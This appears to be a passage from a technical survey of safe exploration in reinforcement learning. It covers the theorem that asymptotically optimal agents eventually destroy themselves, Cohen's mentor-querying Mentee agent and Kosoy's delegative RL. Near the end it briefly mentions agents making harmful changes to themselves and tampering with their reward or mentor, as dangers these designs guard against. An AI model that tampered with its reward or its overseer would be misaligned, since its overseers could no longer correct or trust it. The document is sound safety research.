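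Unlike the other two agents, Inq doesn't commit to finishing an expedition. It draws again on every step, so it completes a ten-step expedition only if it happens to choose the right action ten times in a row. Committing to long expeditions would make its value drop sharply infinitely often, as happens with Thompson sampling, even though it looks more efficient. Inq is strongly optimal if its effective horizon stays bounded, as it does with a fixed discount factor.

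BayesExp and Inq choose exploratory actions purely for information, without weighing the reward they might lose. Thompson sampling explores only where some plausible environment offers a high reward. This gives little protection, because an environment in which a fatal-looking action leads to high reward can remain plausible until the agent tries the action.

Leike and colleagues saw that this was dangerous. They wrote that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps in case they contain "hidden treasure". *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, similarly concludes that in uncertain environments with traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores boldly enough to fall in. In the slot machine example, the left lever pays 0.5, and the right lever either pays 1 on every pull or breaks the machine. If the right lever is the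 good one, an agent that sticks to the left lever permanently gets 0.5 less per pull than it could. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore eventually pull the right lever, including in the world where that breaks the machine.

### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues (2020) extended this point from traps to events of any kind. They assume that the true environment is computable, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent's value in the true environment does not come arbitrarily close to 1 as time goes on. This last condition, which they call the No Heaven assumption, still allows the agent to receive a reward of 1 on infinitely many steps.

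An event, such as the agent's destruction, is a set of complete histories. The agent has continuing access to an event if it keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. More exactly, there must be

- a kind of situation that a program can recognise and that recurs infinitely often,
- a computable way of acting for a fixed number of steps, and
- a probability ε above zero, such that acting this way in this situation always has at least that chance of causing the event.

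If no such combination exists, the event has become inaccessible. The theorem is that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and the No Heaven assumption holds, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a bridge every day. If it turns left in the middle and drives forward two steps, it hits the railing, which gives way with probability 0.2 and drops the robot into the river. The robot has hit the railing four times and survived.

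Another possible world behaves exactly like the real one until the robot has driven at the railing five times, then gives a reward of 1 on every step after that. A program can describe this world by running the program for the real world, counting the attempts, and changing the rewards after the fifth. The robot must therefore eventually act optimally there too.

If the robot never makes a fifth attempt, it cannot distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves the same way and earns the same rewards in both. By the No Heaven assumption, its value eventually stays some distance below 1, say at 0.7 or less. But in the imaginary world, whenever the robot is one step short of completing a fifth attempt, the best available value is 1, so the gap is at least 0.3. If the robot is in this position infinitely often and always stops there, the gap never shrinks to zero, which contradicts strong optimality.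 The robot must therefore make the fifth attempt. By the same argument, with an imaginary world in which the reward comes after the sixth attempt, it must make a sixth, and so on without end.

The argument requires the robot to be infinitely often one step short of completing the sequence, and the proof establishes this one action at a time. The robot is in the middle of the bridge infinitely often, so it must turn left there infinitely often. It is then infinitely often one step short of turning left and driving forward once, so it must do that infinitely often too. The same reasoning applies to the last step. The general result, which Cohen and colleagues call the Try Everything lemma, is that in any recognisable situation that recurs infinitely often, a strongly optimal agent carries out every computable course of action, for any number of steps, infinitely often.

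Multiplying the chances of surviving each attempt at the railing gives the robot at most a 0.8ⁿ chance of surviving n attempts, which is 11 per cent after 10 attempts and about 1 in 70,000 after 50. A railing that gave way once in a thousand attempts would only delay the fall, because the chance of surviving infinitely many attempts would still be zero. The robot avoids the river only if it eventually can no longer try the railing, for example because its motor fails or its owners lock it in a room.

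### What counts as destroyed or disabled

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave destruction undefined. One could define it as a reward of 0 on every later step, or as the point after which the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. But any such definition is open to objections. If an agent had arranged for a copy of itself to carry on elsewhere, for example, some people would deny that it had been destroyed. The theorem doesn't depend on a particular definition because it holds for every event, so a sceptical reader could define destruction as the set of histories that they would describe that way.

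The theorem is general enough to cover accidents that harm other people too, but only if they leave a trace in the agent's history. Cohen and colleagues define an event as a set of sequences of actions, observations and rewards, so the theorem as stated does not cover harm that the agent never observes.

They call an agent incapacitated when it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They concede that this would be a strange description of a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot that lost every means of self-destruction would also lose most other abilities. Mental hospitals, they note, know that even a pen gives a patient the means.

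But an event can also be "inaccessible" to an agent that isn't disabled. Suppose engineers strengthen the railing after every collision, so that it gives way with probability 1/4 the first time, 1/16 the second time, 1/64 the third time and so on. No single ε is below all of these numbers, so the fall is inaccessible by the definition, even though the robot can drive at the railing any number of times. Its chance of surviving every attempt is about 69 per cent. The theorem therefore allows a third possibility besides destruction and disability, which is that the world becomes safer fast enough.

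### Weakly optimal agents

A weakly optimal agent can pass up a reward and still be weakly optimal if the opportunity comes rarely enough. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider only situations that occur regularly, meaning on a fraction of steps that stays above zero in the long run. A bridge crossing every thousand steps is regular, but a crossing on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is not, even though it recurs infinitely often. Their second theorem is that, for weakly optimal agents, any event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

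The published proof of this version appears to have a gap. It shows that the agent cannot regularly hold back when it is one step short of completing an untried sequence, but then concludes that this happens only finitely often. It could also happen infinitely often but ever more rarely. The missing step doesn't matter when a single action can cause the event, because the agent is then one step short every time the situation occurs, but it does matter for longer sequences. With a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent reward of 1 that starts after 50 more steps is worth only about 0.005 now, so an agent earning 0.5 loses nothing by not starting the sequence. If it rarely gets partway through the sequence by accident, turning back hardly affects its average gap.

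This leaves some doubt about weakly optimal agents in general, but probably less about the known ones. Cohen and colleagues state that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything, even when the No Heaven assumption fails. BayesExp, for instance, explores in bursts that grow longer as its threshold falls.

### How far the result reaches

The No Heaven assumption excludes very little. A robot whose value settles at 0.999 satisfies it and must still keep driving at the railing forever, because doing so has a value of 1 in some imaginary world. The robot would be exempt only if its value kept returning arbitrarily close to the maximum. A designer could arrange this by permanently giving near-maximal reward and building an agent that recognises that the reward is permanent. But Cohen and colleagues observe that this would basically freeze the agent's policy and leave it no reason to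 learn anything more.

The infinite time span is a more serious limitation. The theorem sets no date by which the agent must be destroyed or disabled. If each exploration has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent that explores with probability 1/t, that agent has an 87 per cent chance of surviving a million steps and an 81 per cent chance of surviving a billion, even though its chance of surviving forever is zero. Inq may take far longer to reach some dangers. If a particular ten-step expedition leads to one, and nothing else prompts the same actions, the chance of completing it on any given run of ten steps is at most about 4 in 10³¹, so most machines would wear out first. Where traps are common, however, destruction need not take long. In a small simulated grid dotted with traps, all three agents explored until they fell in.

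The guarantee of optimality is just as remote, so it gives no assurance of good performance during the lifetime of any real machine. Leike's thesis notes that asymptotic optimality places no requirement on any finite number of steps, so an agent can be arbitrarily lazy at first. It could copy a careful human for a trillion steps before it starts exploring and still be asymptotically optimal.

The imaginary worlds in the proof are absurd, and a sensible agent would give little weight to the idea that a fifth collision brings permanent bliss. An asymptotically optimal agent can't act on that judgment, because it must do well in each computable world separately. A world with a probability of one in a trillion therefore constrains its behaviour as much as a likely one. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never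 tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out for the rest of his life. A Bayes-optimal agent can likewise choose not to test a possibility it considers unlikely.

Relaxing the standard slightly doesn't help. Suppose an agent only has to come within 0.05 of the best possible value in every computable world. If it is earning 0.5, the same argument applies, because ignoring an offer of 1 leaves a gap of 0.5. Considering fewer worlds helps only if it removes the doubt about which actions are fatal. The slot machine example had only two possible worlds, and the agent still had to gamble.

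An agent can explore without being destroyed or disabled if none of its mistakes are irreversible. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if the value an agent loses by having behaved badly before switching to the best policy shrinks to zero as time passes. They prove that in such an environment, with some conditions on discounting, an agent has sublinear regret if the expected gap between its value and the best policy's goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues compare this kind of safety to childhood, when parents try to ensure that a child may break an arm but not a neck. The child explores under this protection and ideally learns enough to judge which unknown dangers to avoid as an adult.

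## Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor

After proving that relentless exploration leads to ruin, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee. Whenever Mentee explores to gain information, a mentor chooses the action. On every other step, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward under its own beliefs. In a forum post about the work, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one of the designers explained that exploration isn't safe, so a person or some other trusted entity should do it for the agent.

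The designers only need to trust the mentor not to cause the kind of accident they are worried about; it does not have to be an expert. They suggest a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. A safe but mediocre program would also work, since Mentee can learn to outperform it.

Other researchers have proposed that the mentor watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better when the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, because blocking interferes less with an otherwise successful agent. But Mentee only needs a mentor that acts safely, and such a mentor may not always recognise danger. It may avoid a deadly sequence of actions only because the sequence is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger if the agent began it.

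### When Mentee asks

Mentee keeps a posterior over world-models, which include every computable environment, as they do for AIXI, and another over policies that the mentor might be following. It updates the first after every step but the second only after a query, because it sees the mentor act only then.

Like BayesExp and Inq, Mentee measures information by how far its beliefs shift. For a query,

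gain = Σ new probability × log₂(new probability / old probability)

The sum runs over every pair of a world-model and a mentor policy. If Mentee considers four pairs equally likely and a query rules out three, the gain is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Mentee has to decide whether to ask before it knows what the mentor will do, so it averages the gain over the actions and percepts it considers possible.

Because isolated exploratory steps are not enough in general environments, Mentee considers exploration periods of every length m. It asks with probability

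Σ (over m) Σ (over k from 0 to m − 1) 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, η × G(m, k)/m)

Here G(m, k) is the gain Mentee expected, k steps ago, from letting the mentor act for the next m steps, and η is a constant the designer chooses. There are m values of k for each m, so periods of length m have a total weight of 1/(m(m + 1)). This weight is 1/2 for one step, 1/6 for two and 1/12 for three, and the weights for all lengths add up to 1. The query probability is a weighted average of η times the expected gain per step, with each term capped at 1. For example, if η is 1 and Mentee has lately expected 0.2 bits per step from periods of every length, it asks with probability 0.2.

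The weights come from Inq, which chooses its exploratory actions itself. As with Inq, periods that began on earlier steps still count. A ten-step period that looked informative at the start adds the same amount to the query probability on all ten steps, so Mentee has some chance of asking until the period ends. Cohen and colleagues need this for their proofs, because they can't infer anything about the agent's future accuracy from an expected gain that the agent has no chance of collecting.

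### A gain that shrinks with practice

A two-armed bandit shows how the expected gain declines. Each lever pays either 1 or 0, and the agent starts out considering every payout probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. The first pull of a lever has an expected gain of 0.28 bits. After 10 pulls, half of them successful, one more is worth 0.058 bits. After 100 it is worth 0.0070 bits, and after 1,000 about 0.0007. For large n, the gain is roughly 0.72/n bits, or 1/(2n) in the natural units that the paper uses. (The published formula has ln(n + 3) where the equation before it gives ln(n + 2). The slip triples the gain for large n but leaves it proportional to 1/n.)

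Suppose η is 1 and only the mentor ever pulls this lever, which it does on every query. After n queries, Mentee then asks with a probability of about 0.72/n on each step. This gives roughly 1,200 queries in the first million steps and 38,000 in the first billion. Mentee never stops asking, but it asks on a smaller and smaller share of the steps.

### Two guarantees

Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems about Mentee. They assume that its effective horizon stays bounded, that its world-models include the true environment, and that its list of policies includes the mentor's. Both priors must also have finite entropy. Then, with probability 1,

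- the probability of asking goes to zero, and
- in the limit, Mentee's value is at least as high as the value of handing control to the mentor from then on.

Entropy measures how much Mentee has left to learn. A prior over 1,024 equally likely pairs has an entropy of 10 bits. A prior over infinitely many pairs can also have finite entropy if its weights fall fast enough. For example, weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on give 2 bits. For Inq, Cohen and colleagues keep the entropy finite by making the weights shrink slightly faster with program length than AIXI's do.

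Over its lifetime, Mentee can expect to gain at most as much information as the entropy of its prior. With 10 bits to learn, it should therefore expect to make at most 100 queries that each have an expected gain of 0.1 bits or more. The expected number of such queries may be higher in the real world than in Mentee's average over possible worlds. But the true pair makes up 1/1,024 of that average, so the number is at most 1,024 times larger, or 102,400. This limit is very loose, but it is finite. If the expected gain from a query kept reaching 0.1 bits forever, Mentee would ask with at least some fixed probability each time, and the number of queries would eventually pass any finite limit. The expected gain must therefore eventually stay below 0.1 bits. The same argument works for any smaller amount and for longer periods.

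This argument doesn't apply to the bandit's prior, which spreads its weight over a continuum of payout probabilities, so the possible gain has no upper limit. In the bandit, the query probability falls only because the agent learns less from each query than from the one before.

The second theorem follows from the first. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from queries, it must be predicting the results of the mentor's policy accurately. It also predicts the results of its own policy accurately, as any Bayesian agent eventually does. Suppose both estimates are within 0.01 of the truth and the true value of the mentor's policy is 0.60. Mentee estimates that value at 0.59 or more, and chooses its own policy because it estimates that policy's value to be at least as high. The true value of Mentee's policy must then be at least 0.58, and the possible shortfall shrinks to zero as the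 estimates improve.

AIXI has no such protection from a bad prior. If Mentee had the dogmatic prior that makes AIXI 91 per cent sure that departing from one policy leads to hell, and were certain that its mentor was about to depart from that policy, it would expect to gain about 0.44 bits of information by letting the mentor act. With η at 1, one-step periods alone would then give it a 22 per cent probability of asking. The low reward it expects in hell would not reduce that probability, because the query rule ignores reward.

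Neither theorem gives a rate, but *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains one without measuring information. On step t, the agent starts a stretch of mentor control with probability t^(−1/3), and the stretches slowly lengthen. This schedule takes a lot of the mentor's time. By my calculation, with a discount factor of 0.9, the mentor still controls about 19 per cent of steps around step one million and 3 per cent around step one billion.

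Cohen and colleagues had avoided preset schedules because they can miss events that become ever rarer. An agent that asks with probability 1/t has a 29 per cent chance of never asking on any of steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The two results are compatible because their guarantees differ. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent may fall short of its best mentor on a shrinking fraction of steps, and those steps can include the rare events. Mentee falls short by any given margin only finitely many times, but nobody knows how long it takes for those shortfalls to end.

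Plaut and colleagues object that Bayesian designs of this kind need a prior that contains the true world, or something close to it, and a posterior that a computer can calculate. A finite list of possible worlds meets both requirements but is often unrealistic. Mentee's list contains all computable environments, which makes the first assumption mild, but no computer can calculate the resulting posterior. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, leaves open exactly how uncomputable Mentee is, and suggests that it could be more uncomputable than AIXI, depending on which mentor policies it considers.

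### A grid with traps

To test Mentee, Cohen and colleagues had to approximate it in a very simple world, a 10-by-10 grid with walls, traps and reward dispensers. A dispenser gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 on each step and is at least five moves from the start. Each cell contains a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that enters one receives a reward of −30 on every step forever. The mentor avoids the traps but otherwise moves at random.

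The agents plan six steps ahead by sampling possible futures. At first, they consider each cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Mentee also assumes that in each cell the mentor picks at random from some fixed set of directions. There are 15 such sets per cell, so there are 15¹⁰⁰ possible mentor policies and the prior entropy is about 391 bits.

Mentee had the best average result over 20 runs, ahead of BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. It asked the mentor on 0.067 of steps (plus or minus 0.025), about one step in 15. Its query probability declined slowly, and its approximate planning made it slow to return each time the mentor led it away from a dispenser.

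Mentee was almost certain to beat the three unaided agents, which fell into traps, because one step in a trap cancels 30 successful visits to a dispenser and only Mentee had help from a mentor who knew where the traps were. Beating the mentor is better evidence that Mentee learned something, but a random walker is easy to beat, since an agent only has to find a dispenser and stay there. The researchers report similar results with other random seeds. They did not include an agent that asks the same mentor on a fixed schedule, so the experiment can't show whether the elaborate information rule is worth having.

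The grid also makes Mentee's unsupervised steps unusually safe. An unknown cell has a one-in-four chance of containing a trap and a one-in-four chance of containing a dispenser, so entering it has an expected immediate reward of about −7.3. An agent that maximises expected reward will stay out and wait for the mentor to show it which cells are harmless. A prior that gave traps a low probability would have made the test harder.

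### Fatal steps that Mentee takes without asking

Cohen and colleagues concede that Mentee has no overall safety guarantee. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but it may generalise badly from what it has seen and destroy itself on an exploiting step. This gap is serious because the query probability goes to zero, so nearly all of Mentee's steps are eventually exploiting steps.

Suppose a delivery robot's mentor always crosses the river by the bridge, even when the river is frozen. After enough queries, the robot can predict what the mentor will do and what will happen, so it expects to learn almost nothing by asking. But its world-models still make different predictions about the ice. The robot assigns 80 per cent probability to worlds where crossing on the ice would raise its value from 0.6 to 0.9, and 20 per cent to worlds where the ice breaks and its value drops to 0. The expected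 value of crossing on the ice is 0.72, so the robot drives onto it without asking. The query rule depends only on how much the robot expects to learn from the mentor, not on what the robot is about to do by itself.

A human apprentice might wonder why the mentor never uses the ice. But Mentee treats the world and the mentor's policy as independent, so learning that the mentor stays off the ice changes its beliefs about the mentor but not about the ice.

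Mentee also does some exploring itself. Its exploiting policy is Bayes-optimal, so, like AIXI, it sometimes tries an action whose outcome is uncertain.

The two-world problem, in which one of two first moves is fatal, shows that Mentee can fail even when the mentor could teach it everything at once. No exploration period can begin before the first step, so only the terms with k = 0 count, and they add up to at most 0.645 however large η is. Mentee therefore has at least a 35 per cent chance of not asking. It then takes whichever action its prior favours, which is fatal if the less likely world is the real one. A designer could fix this case by making Mentee ask on each of its first thousand steps, and both theorems would still hold. But the robot might reach the ice after those steps, when Mentee is no longer certain to ask.

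Like asymptotic optimality, the second theorem concerns only how well the agent does from its current history onward, so it holds even for a robot at the bottom of the river. Plaut and colleagues therefore group Mentee's reward guarantee with those in which past errors, even catastrophic ones, don't count against the agent.

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) is also cautious when it exploits. Kosoy had already taken another approach. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent may take an action in a given state only after seeing the mentor take it in that state. They could not use this rule for Mentee, because in a general environment the agent may never be in the same state twice.

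## Delegative reinforcement learning

Mentee asks for help when it expects to learn something from its mentor, regardless of which action it was about to take. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent instead considers the action it wants to take, and may take it only if every hypothesis it still finds plausible implies that the mentor might do the same. Kosoy proved that in MDPs with finitely many states, such an agent probably avoids every trap, rarely needs its mentor in the long run, and can eventually do much better than the mentor.

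### Joint guesses about the world and the mentor

The agent knows how much reward each state gives, but not which actions lead to which states. It starts with N hypotheses, which it considers equally likely. Each hypothesis specifies a full set of transition probabilities and the policy the mentor would follow if those probabilities were correct. At each step, the agent can take an ordinary action or delegate the step to the mentor. The mentor's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent observes both the action and the next state.

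Unlike Mentee, which treats the world and the mentor's policy as independent, Kosoy's agent pairs each world with a mentor, which makes the mentor's behaviour evidence about the world. For this to work, the mentor's behaviour has to bear some relation to what is dangerous. Kosoy therefore assumes that under every hypothesis the mentor is ε-sane, where ε is a number between 0 and 1. In every state, an ε-sane mentor

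- never takes an action that leads into a trap, and
- takes a long-run optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

Both conditions are defined by letting the discount factor γ approach 1, so that the agent gives more weight to the distant future. Kosoy multiplies discounted reward by 1 − γ, which keeps values between 0 and 1. An action is safe if, in this limit, the best value still available after taking it is as high as after any other action in that state. A detour that wastes 50 steps is safe because it loses at most 50 × (1 − γ) in value, which shrinks to zero in the limit. An action that leads to a trap is unsafe because the loss does not shrink as γ approaches 1. Long-run optimality is stricter because the action must be the best one for every γ above some threshold, which rules out the detour. A mentor that takes the detour nine times out of ten and the best route the tenth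 time can still be 0.05-sane.

### When the agent delegates

The agent divides time into intervals of T steps and keeps a posterior over its hypotheses. It works as follows:

1. At the start of an interval, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the posterior, as in Thompson sampling, and adopts an optimal policy for it.
2. On each step, it looks up the action that this policy recommends. If there is any surviving hypothesis under which the mentor would never take that action in the present state, the agent delegates. Otherwise it takes the action itself.
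3. It updates the posterior using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's action.
4. It drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η, and rescales the rest.

If the agent drops the hypothesis it is following, it spends the rest of the interval taking any action that the mentor might take under every surviving hypothesis. If there is no such action, it delegates.

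The rule keeps the agent out of traps because a sane mentor never enters one. If the mentor might take an action under a given hypothesis, that action must be safe in a world where the hypothesis is true. So if the mentor might take an action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible, and the true hypothesis is among them, the action is safe in the real world. The agent does not need to have seen the mentor take the action, because each hypothesis specifies how likely the mentor is to take it.

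Dropping unlikely hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks. Without this step, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could block a useful action.

In the two-world problem, the agent starts with two hypotheses. In the first world the mentor always takes a, and in the second it always takes b. Suppose the agent draws the second hypothesis, which recommends b. The agent delegates because the mentor never takes b in the first world. It would also have delegated if it had drawn the first hypothesis, because the mentor never takes a in the second world. The mentor then takes a, which is impossible under the second hypothesis, so the agent drops that hypothesis and takes a on every later step. It delegates only once and has no regret.

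### Outperforming a mediocre mentor

Kosoy's agent takes longer on the frozen river problem, where Mentee fails, but it gets the right answer. Suppose a delivery robot considers two hypotheses equally likely. Either the ice holds and the mentor crosses on it one time in ten, or the ice breaks and the mentor always uses the bridge. When the robot samples the first hypothesis, its preferred action is to cross the ice, but under the second the mentor would never cross it, so the robot delegates to the mentor.

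If the ice breaks, the mentor takes the bridge every time, and each observation of this multiplies the odds that the ice holds by 0.9. With η = 0.01, the robot drops the hypothesis that the ice holds after 44 delegations and never drives onto the ice. If the ice holds, the mentor crosses on it after about ten delegations on average. That crossing eliminates the other hypothesis, and the robot can use the ice from then on. If crossing on the ice is worth 0.9 and using the bridge is worth 0.6, the mentor averages 0.63 and the robot gets 0.9.

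The robot can do this because it needs the mentor only to show it which actions are safe. It then works out which safe action is best from what it knows about the rewards and has learned about the world. The mentor has to take the best action sometimes, because otherwise the robot might never find out that that action is safe.

Delegating on every step would also avoid traps, but Kosoy points out that it can leave the agent with large regret. In a slot machine with ten levers and no traps, a mentor who pulls levers at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. If one lever pays 1 and the others pay nothing, an agent that always delegates earns 0.1 per step on average, however long it plays.

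### The bounds

Kosoy measures regret on the same scale as value, so a regret of 1 means that the agent has lost everything it could have had. For γ close enough to 1, she proves that in every world on the agent's list

regret < C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (τ + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

Here A is the number of actions, and C is a constant that she does not calculate. τ measures roughly how many steps' worth of reward a recoverable mistake can lose. With high probability, the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4).

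Regret therefore falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the horizon 1/(1 − γ). With a horizon of 10,000 steps, the factor (1 − γ)^(1/4) is 0.1. Reducing it to 0.01 requires a horizon 10,000 times longer, or 100 million steps. Over the same change, the corresponding factor for delegations rises only from 10 to 100. Total regret, measured in steps' worth of reward, grows by a factor of 1,000, which is sublinear in the horizon but still means the learner improves slowly.

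The number of hypotheses, N, matters even more. The bound grows as N to the power 3/2, apart from a small logarithmic factor, so ten times as many hypotheses make it about 32 times larger. Bringing it back down would require a horizon about a million times longer. Part of this growth comes from a crude step in the argument. Kosoy first bounds the average regret over all N worlds, and this bound grows only as the square root of N. She then multiplies it by N, because the regret in any one world cannot exceed N times the average.

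For realistic numbers the bound is very loose. With ten hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1, and the generous assumptions that C = 1 and τ = 0, the bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, until the horizon passes about 35 million steps. The agent may do far better than its bound, as it does in the two-world problem, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Why the bounds hold

The proof begins with an imaginary agent that is told the truth whenever it is about to drop the true hypothesis. This agent never enters a trap. The real agent behaves in the same way unless it drops the true hypothesis. Each time it drops a hypothesis, the chance that it is dropping the true one is at most η, and it can drop at most N − 1 of the N hypotheses. With eight hypotheses and η = 0.01, the total risk is therefore at most 7 per cent.

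Kosoy bounds the number of delegations by counting information, much as Cohen and colleagues did for Mentee. When the agent delegates because its preferred action failed the test, two hypotheses with probabilities of at least η disagree about the mentor. Under the one the agent is following, the mentor takes that action with a probability above ε, and under the other, the mentor never takes it. Watching the mentor therefore helps the agent distinguish between them. With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the expected gain from each delegation is at least 0.00055 bits. Eight equally likely hypotheses leave 3 bits to learn, so the imaginary agent's expected number of delegations, averaged over the eight worlds, is at most about 5,500. Lowering η to 0.001 cuts the risk of discarding the true hypothesis to 0.7 per cent but raises this bound to about 55,000.

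The agent can lose reward in four ways, and each contributes a term to the average regret:

- It may drop the true hypothesis, which contributes ηN.
- It may end an interval in a poor position, which contributes τ/T.
- It may follow a wrong hypothesis for an interval, which contributes the square root of (1 − γ)T ln N/η.
- It may delegate to a mediocre mentor, which contributes (1 − γ)T ln N/η² × (1/ε + A).

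An agent that follows a wrong hypothesis loses reward only if that hypothesis leads to different rewards from the right one, and the agent can then use the rewards to help tell which is right. Because there is a limited amount to learn, this loss cannot continue forever. The delegation term is pessimistic because the proof treats the whole interval as lost if the agent delegates even once during it.

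A smaller η makes the agent less likely to drop the true hypothesis, but it increases the last two terms. Longer intervals reduce the second term but also increase the last two. If η shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4), which gives the bound.

### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee depends on the true hypothesis being among those the agent considers. Suppose the ice holds in January and breaks in March, but the robot considers only two hypotheses, that the ice always holds and that it always breaks. When the mentor crosses the ice in January, the robot rules out the second. In March it drives onto the ice without asking the mentor, who would have known better, because its remaining hypothesis gives it no reason to delegate.

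The mentor can also fail to be sane. If it is too timid ever to use safe ice, the robot avoids that ice too and loses some reward. If the mentor sometimes takes a fatal risk, the robot may conclude that doing so is safe and take the risk on every crossing.

A list long enough to include the truth may be far too long for the bound to be useful. If the agent doesn't know 30 independent yes-or-no facts, there are about a billion possible worlds, and the factor N^(3/2) is about 3.5 × 10¹³.

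Plaut and colleagues object to the assumption that the number of states is finite. With a long enough horizon, an agent in such a world can query its mentor in every state, whereas a real agent probably never sees the same state twice. They also describe Kosoy's bound as linear in the number of states, but her formula depends on the number of hypotheses and does not include the number of states. A larger world might still have a larger τ.

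Finally, the designer must know the horizon in advance, because η and T depend on it. An agent with eight hypotheses and η fixed at 0.01 may have up to a 7 per cent chance of discarding the true hypothesis and entering a trap. Entering a trap early in a run of a billion steps loses a thousand times as much as it would in a run of a million. The bound for any single agent is therefore linear in the horizon. Kosoy's sublinear bound describes a family of agents, each designed for a different horizon, and those with longer horizons are more cautious.

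### Learning what the mentor wants

In an earlier forum post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Kosoy considered an agent that doesn't know the reward function and never sees a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from their behavior. Each of the agent's hypotheses includes a reward function as well as a world, and the mentor knows the true version of both.

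The mentor's choices now have to show which actions are good as well as which are safe. A mentor who takes the best action one time in twenty would be little help, because the agent could not tell that action from the others. Kosoy therefore assumes a mentor who is less likely to take an action the more value it loses. If an action loses L of the total value, the mentor takes it at most e^(−βL) times as often as the mentor's most frequent action. The number β measures how rational the mentor is, and it must grow faster than the horizon to the power 2/3.

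For a horizon of a million steps, that power is 10,000. A mentor with β = 100,000 is at most e^(−50,000) times as likely to enter a trap that destroys half the total value as to take its favourite action, so it practically never enters one. Wasting one step loses only a millionth of the total value, so the mentor may do that about 90 per cent as often as it takes its favourite action.

Suppose an agent has three actions but doesn't know which one leads to a trap, which earns nothing and which earns 1. The mentor might take the best action on 52.5 per cent of steps and the one that earns nothing on nearly all the rest. The agent delegates until it is fairly sure which action the mentor prefers, then takes that action from then on. Because the two frequencies are close, this may take hundreds of delegations. But if the agent identifies the right action, it earns close to 1 per step, compared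 with the mentor's 0.525.

The agent acts alone when some action has an expected loss below 1/(β × t^(1/3)), where t is the horizon. In the example, this threshold is one ten-millionth of the total value. Since taking the useless action once loses a millionth, the agent needs to be about 90 per cent sure that it has picked the right action. Acting alone a million times at this threshold loses at most a tenth of the total value. The agent delegates at most of the order of t^(2/3) times, or 10,000, and loses roughly 1/β each time, which also adds up to a tenth. Both losses approach zero as the horizon grows only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

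This theorem implies that the mentor in some sense knows the true world, which Kosoy concedes is unrealistic. She therefore also considers a mentor who has only beliefs about it. If the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated, the agent comes to act as well as anyone with those beliefs could. The builders of such an agent cannot expect more from it than their own knowledge allows, but *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents this as arguably the best available result.

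*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) then weakened the requirement on the mentor to ε-sanity and let the agent see the reward. With a horizon of n steps, total regret grows as n^(3/4), compared with n^(2/3) for the inverse version. Over a million steps, these factors are about 32,000 and 10,000. The inverse version also covers environments that aren't MDPs, whereas Kosoy did not expect the version with a merely sane mentor to work in arbitrary environments.

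The proof of Kosoy's new result assumes that the agent can reach every state from the start. This assumption only excludes states that the agent could never enter, so it still allows traps. In the two-world problem, for example, the agent can reach the trap from the start but can't get back. Michael Cohen, of the Mentee paper, had suspected that the assumption limited the result to ergodic MDPs.

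In 2018, Kosoy described a further weakness of learning values from a mentor's actions. Someone who declines to play Garry Kasparov at chess for $100 may be afraid of losing or may not want the money, so the refusal doesn't show whether a machine that could beat Kasparov should play.

### Dangers the mentor cannot remove

Ordinary ε-sanity is an unreasonable assumption when every step already carries some chance of catastrophe. Any delay then loses long-run value, so a sane mentor would have to remove the danger by the fastest possible route, and a mentor who could do that would hardly need the agent.

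*New paper* (2019), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Kosoy's paper, mentions a variant that the paper left out, in which the agent can prevent catastrophes that its mentor could not prevent alone. The mentor has to be fully sane only after the danger has passed, and its behaviour before then may lose some long-run value.

In Kosoy's example, a secret code ends the danger. Suppose the code has 30 binary digits, and each step carries a one in 24 million chance of catastrophe. A mentor who tries digits at random would need on the order of a billion steps to find the code, so catastrophe would almost certainly come first. Confirming a wrong code would also be fatal, but the mentor recognises the right code once someone has entered it and almost never confirms a wrong one. An agent with a short list of candidate codes can therefore enter them one at a time and let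 the mentor decide whether to confirm each one.

MIRI adds that the protection against traps extends to harmful changes an agent might make to itself, and that another variant addresses tampering with the reward or the mentor. It acknowledges that the models still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions.

### What became of the programme

In 2018 Kosoy made delegation part of her learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She wanted a bound that depends on the complexity of the set of hypotheses rather than its size, and thought she was close to one. She also wanted to allow mentors who make serious mistakes at a low rate, and mentors who are not always ready to take over. The bound in the 2019 paper still depends on the number of hypotheses and requires a mentor who never enters a trap.

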